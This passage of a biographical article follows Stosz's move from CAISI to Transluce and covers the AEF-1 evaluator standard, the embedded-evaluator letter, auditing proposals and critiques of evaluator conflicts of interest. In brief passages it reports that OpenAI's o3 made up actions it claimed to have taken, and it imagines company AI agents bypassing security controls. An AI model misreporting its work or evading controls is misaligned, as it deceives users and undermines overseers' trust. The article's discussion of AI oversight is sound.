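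Searches have not found a NIST page or press report confirming that Stosz was acting director. The closest evidence is a NIST presentation of 10 June 2025, a week after the renaming. NIST listed six acting officials under "leadership changes", from the chief financial officer to the head of a laboratory, and described the new center on the next slide without naming anyone in charge. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the list may have covered only recent changes elsewhere in NIST, and Stosz could have become acting director before or after the presentation.

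The claim is still more likely true than not. Transluce used the specific title "Acting Director" to advertise him to professional AI evaluators, some of whom would have known who ran the center. He was one of the institute's senior staff when Kelly left. The job doesn't need Senate confirmation, so a temporary appointment could have happened without a nomination or a public announcement.

If he did hold the post, it was probably between Kelly's departure in February 2025 and the forum's launch in December, when he was already described as "former". The title suggests June or later, because the institute was not called CAISI before then. But people often use an organisation's current name for its earlier years, so he may have led it while it was still the AI Safety Institute. It is not known when he started or left, who appointed him, or whether he was in charge when Lutnick changed the mission.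 There is also no evidence that he helped write the new mission.

The fundraising page is less reliable about what he did there, because it dates OMB's policies on high-risk AI to his time at the center. OMB issued M-24-10 the month before he began at the institute, and neither the institute nor CAISI had authority to set such rules for other agencies.

Collin Burns later served as director until the White House learned that he had worked for Anthropic and had him removed, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Chris Fall succeeded him in April 2026 and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting director. No permanent successor had been reported by early December. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to Kratsios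 and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

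## Transluce and standards for independent evaluators, from 2025

By January 2026, after at least seven years in government, Stosz was working at Transluce, a San Francisco lab. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT, founded the lab and launched it in October 2024. Steinhardt is its chief executive and Schwettmann is its chief scientist.

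### The lab and his post

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can leave a record of its work too long for anyone to read in full. Transluce's Docent software uses AI to help people search such records for strange or unwanted behaviour. More than 25 organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used it, according to *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, the Transluce fundraising page with the disputed biography of Stosz.

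The lab also tests models itself. It examined OpenAI's o3 before release and found that the model persistently made up actions it had supposedly taken for users. In another project, it trained AI "investigators" to look for rare but realistic failures, and they found openly available models that would recommend self-harm.

Transluce hoped to raise $11 million in a year and to spend about 10% of it on governance and public accountability. That share would pay for work on evaluation standards, help for new evaluators and technical analysis for governments. Transluce is also a contractor to the European Union's AI Office. As Head of Governance, Stosz presumably runs this work, but no source describes his duties.

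Stosz's start date at Transluce is unclear. For a launch event in December 2025, Transluce gave Steinhardt and Schwettmann their Transluce titles but described Stosz only as a former acting director of CAISI. Perhaps he hadn't started yet, or Transluce thought the government title would impress the audience more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the earliest dated evidence of his affiliation and lists him as a co-author from Transluce. The latest is a September 2026 open letter that he signed as its Head of Governance.

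### The AI Evaluator Forum

The December event, in San Diego, was the public launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems they did not build. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the forum, counted twelve members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). They include METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. The launch also had speakers from the RAND Corporation and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

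Evaluators have a practical reason to organise. Brundage and colleagues explained that companies usually share confidential information with outsiders under private contracts, and can influence when an evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator who asks for better terms may lose the work to one who doesn't. If all evaluators ask for the same minimum terms, a company has less room to choose the one that asks for least.

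The forum released such a minimum at its launch, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, dated 4 December 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites AEF-1 with Stosz as first author. The next six authors include people from METR, SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The first author listed is usually the main one, so Stosz's role in AEF-1 is much better documented than his role in M-24-10.

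### What AEF-1 asks

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. It sets minimum levels of access (what the company lets the evaluator see and use), transparency (what readers learn about how the evaluation was done) and independence. The independence rules have had the closest public scrutiny, mostly from Bak-Coleman (2026), whose *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* quotes several of them.

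Clause 2.2 bars the company whose system is under evaluation from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Clause 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and clause 2.4 requires it to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. More specific questions follow, such as whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the company or a direct competitor, and whether a competitor owns part of the evaluator.

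Apart from the ban on control, these rules rely mainly on disclosure. An evaluator with a conflict can often still comply by publishing it and letting readers decide how far to trust the results. This suits a young field in which many of the people who understand the largest models have worked for the companies that make them. But readers seldom know enough to tell whether a declared conflict affected a result.

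AEF-1 is voluntary, like NIST's guidance, so the forum can't make a company grant access or an evaluator fill in the checklist. In its September 2026 letter, the forum cited Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Staff from all three helped write the standard, so their adoption is weak evidence of whether other evaluators will accept it. A harder test would be whether a company or government makes AEF-1 a condition of its contracts.

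### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Stosz signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. Several companies had just called for such evaluators, and the letter, published on 18 September, links to posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It welcomes their support, asks every leading AI company to support embedded evaluators too, and sets five conditions.

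The first is independence. Leading AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it. No payment should depend on what the evaluator finds, though a company could still pay a fixed fee. The evaluator must keep full editorial control of its report and must disclose and reduce any conflicts of interest.

Second, a company should work with several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff. A single evaluator might be good at testing for biological risks but know little about chatbots' effects on mental health.

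The third condition covers openness. Evaluators should explain their methods, findings and the access they had. They should be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. The company may remove material from a public report only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy or intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cause problems, since it could apply to almost everything an evaluator sees inside an AI company. The letter limits the exception to "critical interests" but doesn't specify who decides what is critical.

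Fourth, companies must not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions. The letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after a bad report.

Finally, evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data. For example, an evaluator investigating whether a company's own AI agents were bypassing its security controls could read the logs that the company's safety team reads, question an engineer in private and take her findings to the board. The company could delete a customer's name from her report, but not a finding just because it was embarrassing.

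Companies will want safeguards of their own before they agree to this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests company-managed devices, escorted access and logs of what evaluators do, but warns that too much control over evaluators' notes and records would make an assessment less credible. The logs could also show the company which problem an evaluator was investigating before she was ready to discuss it. The paper also recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too friendly with the people they assess. The letter's five conditions do not include rotation, though an evaluator who spends a year inside a company will probably need it.

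More than 100 people had signed the letter when it was published, and Transluce later reported more than 200 signatories. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and Rob Reich, who joined the AI Safety Institute's leadership in the same month as Stosz. Stosz also signed and, like all the signatories, did so in a personal capacity, so the letter is good evidence of his own opinion.

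He is not known to have spoken for it publicly. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) quoted another signatory, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who had led an evaluation team at Anthropic. Duvenaud said the companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks.

Even evaluators with full access may learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which appeared within a week of the letter, asked how to ensure that access produces useful results. Evaluators still need a test that can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. For many risks, no such test exists, or experts disagree about it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report for NPR, also found many open questions about the state of the science. The letter's second and third conditions would help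 a little by letting other specialists see and criticise weak methods, but would not supply better ones.

### What he has put his name to

Stosz is not known to have given an interview, testified to Congress or written an article alone since leaving government. His views can only be inferred from the letter, AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing*, all of which were joint efforts with many other people.

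Stosz is the sixth of 48 authors on *Frontier AI Auditing*. According to a note on its first page, authors other than Miles Brundage do not necessarily endorse every claim, so the paper is weaker evidence of Stosz's views than the letter he signed. It does show the kind of system he has been helping to design.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check AI companies roughly as accountants check their books. Auditors would look at the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety, because a model can do harm before the company releases it. Each audit would state one of four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

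The paper recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, for leading AI developers in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes the top two as not yet possible. It proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of US listed companies. It also proposes that governments require audits when they buy AI, which would use the kind of purchasing power that OMB has over agencies. Nothing specifically links Stosz to that passage.

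*Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, a February 2026 post that Transluce lists among its governance work, is probably by Steinhardt rather than Stosz. It is written in the first person, and an entry on the news aggregator PulseAugur traces it to Steinhardt's blog. The post argues that technical people can do more for governance by building measuring tools than by going into politics. It gives the example of oil and gas companies, which leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. The EU then set standards that relied on satellite checks. Stosz may not agree with the post's argument, since his own career included work at the White House and for a congressional committee.

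### Who pays the evaluators?

In his first post, on 28 November 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that the forum's members were too close to the industry to be called independent. He said that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between all three. He traced much of the money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good and has long supported AI safety research. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, had reported similar attacks on some evaluators in September.

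Some of his examples are weaker than he suggests. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was once a founding adviser to Transluce, but that is a tie between two evaluators, not between an evaluator and an AI company. His comparison with oil is more persuasive. Few people would trust an inspector of oil companies who was funded by those companies' shareholders, even through a charity.

Transluce's own accounts support part of his case. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the lab publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 38% of its revenue came from unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of employees at Anthropic (32%) and OpenAI (6%). No revenue came directly from the companies, and as of 3 November 2026 Transluce had never carried out a paid evaluation, though the policy allows it to.

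The policy forbids any funding that would give a donor editorial control, but a donor can have influence without it. Transluce depends on Anthropic employees, who generally own shares in the company, for a third of its revenue. That gives it a reason to avoid upsetting them, though there is no evidence that it has done so. Its unflattering findings about o3 suggest that it doesn't spare OpenAI, but they are weaker evidence of how it treats Anthropic, whose employees gave more than five times as much.

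The share of money from people with a stake in AI companies could also be higher than 38%, because the policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in May with a large shareholding and donated in June would not count, and neither would an outside investor. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for a similar gap, saying it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce discloses more than he says the standard requires, but its disclosure still doesn't cover every donor with such a stake.

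### Gaps in the conflict rules

After the first post, people involved in the forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed him to AEF-1. This is their only known reply. He read the standard and published his second post on 3 December. In it, he imagines the founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from an investor's charity. While evaluating his old company, he accepts a well-paid job there. Bak-Coleman wrote that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

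His best point is that the checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company now, not whether they left a job there last month or hope to start one next month. Scientific journals usually ask about past interests too, and *PNAS*, for instance, counts those from the previous 48 months. In his example, Transluce's report on how models respond to mental health problems had a co-author who had earlier consulted for OpenAI, one of the companies it evaluated.

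AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts is broader than its checklist and, on any ordinary reading, covers a job offer. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, but METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR seems to have disclosed the talks anyway, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosure section of its assessment. He found no such disclosure in another case, in which a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report evaluating the company. That report's checklist did not mention his old job. People tend to answer only the questions on a form, and one about employment in the past few years would be easy to add.

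AEF-1 does not call for cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, possibly because it was meant as a minimum that small organisations could meet at once. Stosz and his co-authors probably thought the idea was reasonable. A month after AEF-1 came out, *Frontier AI Auditing* called for cooling-off periods for moves in either direction, and at least three of his AEF-1 co-authors also worked on that paper.

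Bak-Coleman also objects that clause 2.2 bars control only by the company under evaluation, so a rival could control the evaluator as long as it disclosed its stake. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, though he concedes that the investment may not have given it control. The September letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point because it says that no leading AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, but it doesn't specify how large a stake counts as ownership.

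Transluce's policy has some of the same gaps. It bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. The ban does not cover siblings' shares or recently ended jobs. Staff must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce decides how to handle them. That could be enough if Transluce is careful, but outsiders have to trust that it is.

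An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not get invited back, and the company never has to give a reason. A better checklist would not solve this problem. The letter asks companies not to retaliate, but it doesn't explain how to tell retaliation from an ordinary decision to hire someone else. Bak-Coleman likens embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a plant can't remove them. Embedded evaluators are there because the company agreed to have them, as the AI Safety Institute's testers were.

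The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because AI companies either test their own models or choose who does. If that body also assigned the evaluators, a company could no longer drop one for an unfavorable report. But the body would need a law, or the companies' consent, to give evaluators access to the companies' models.
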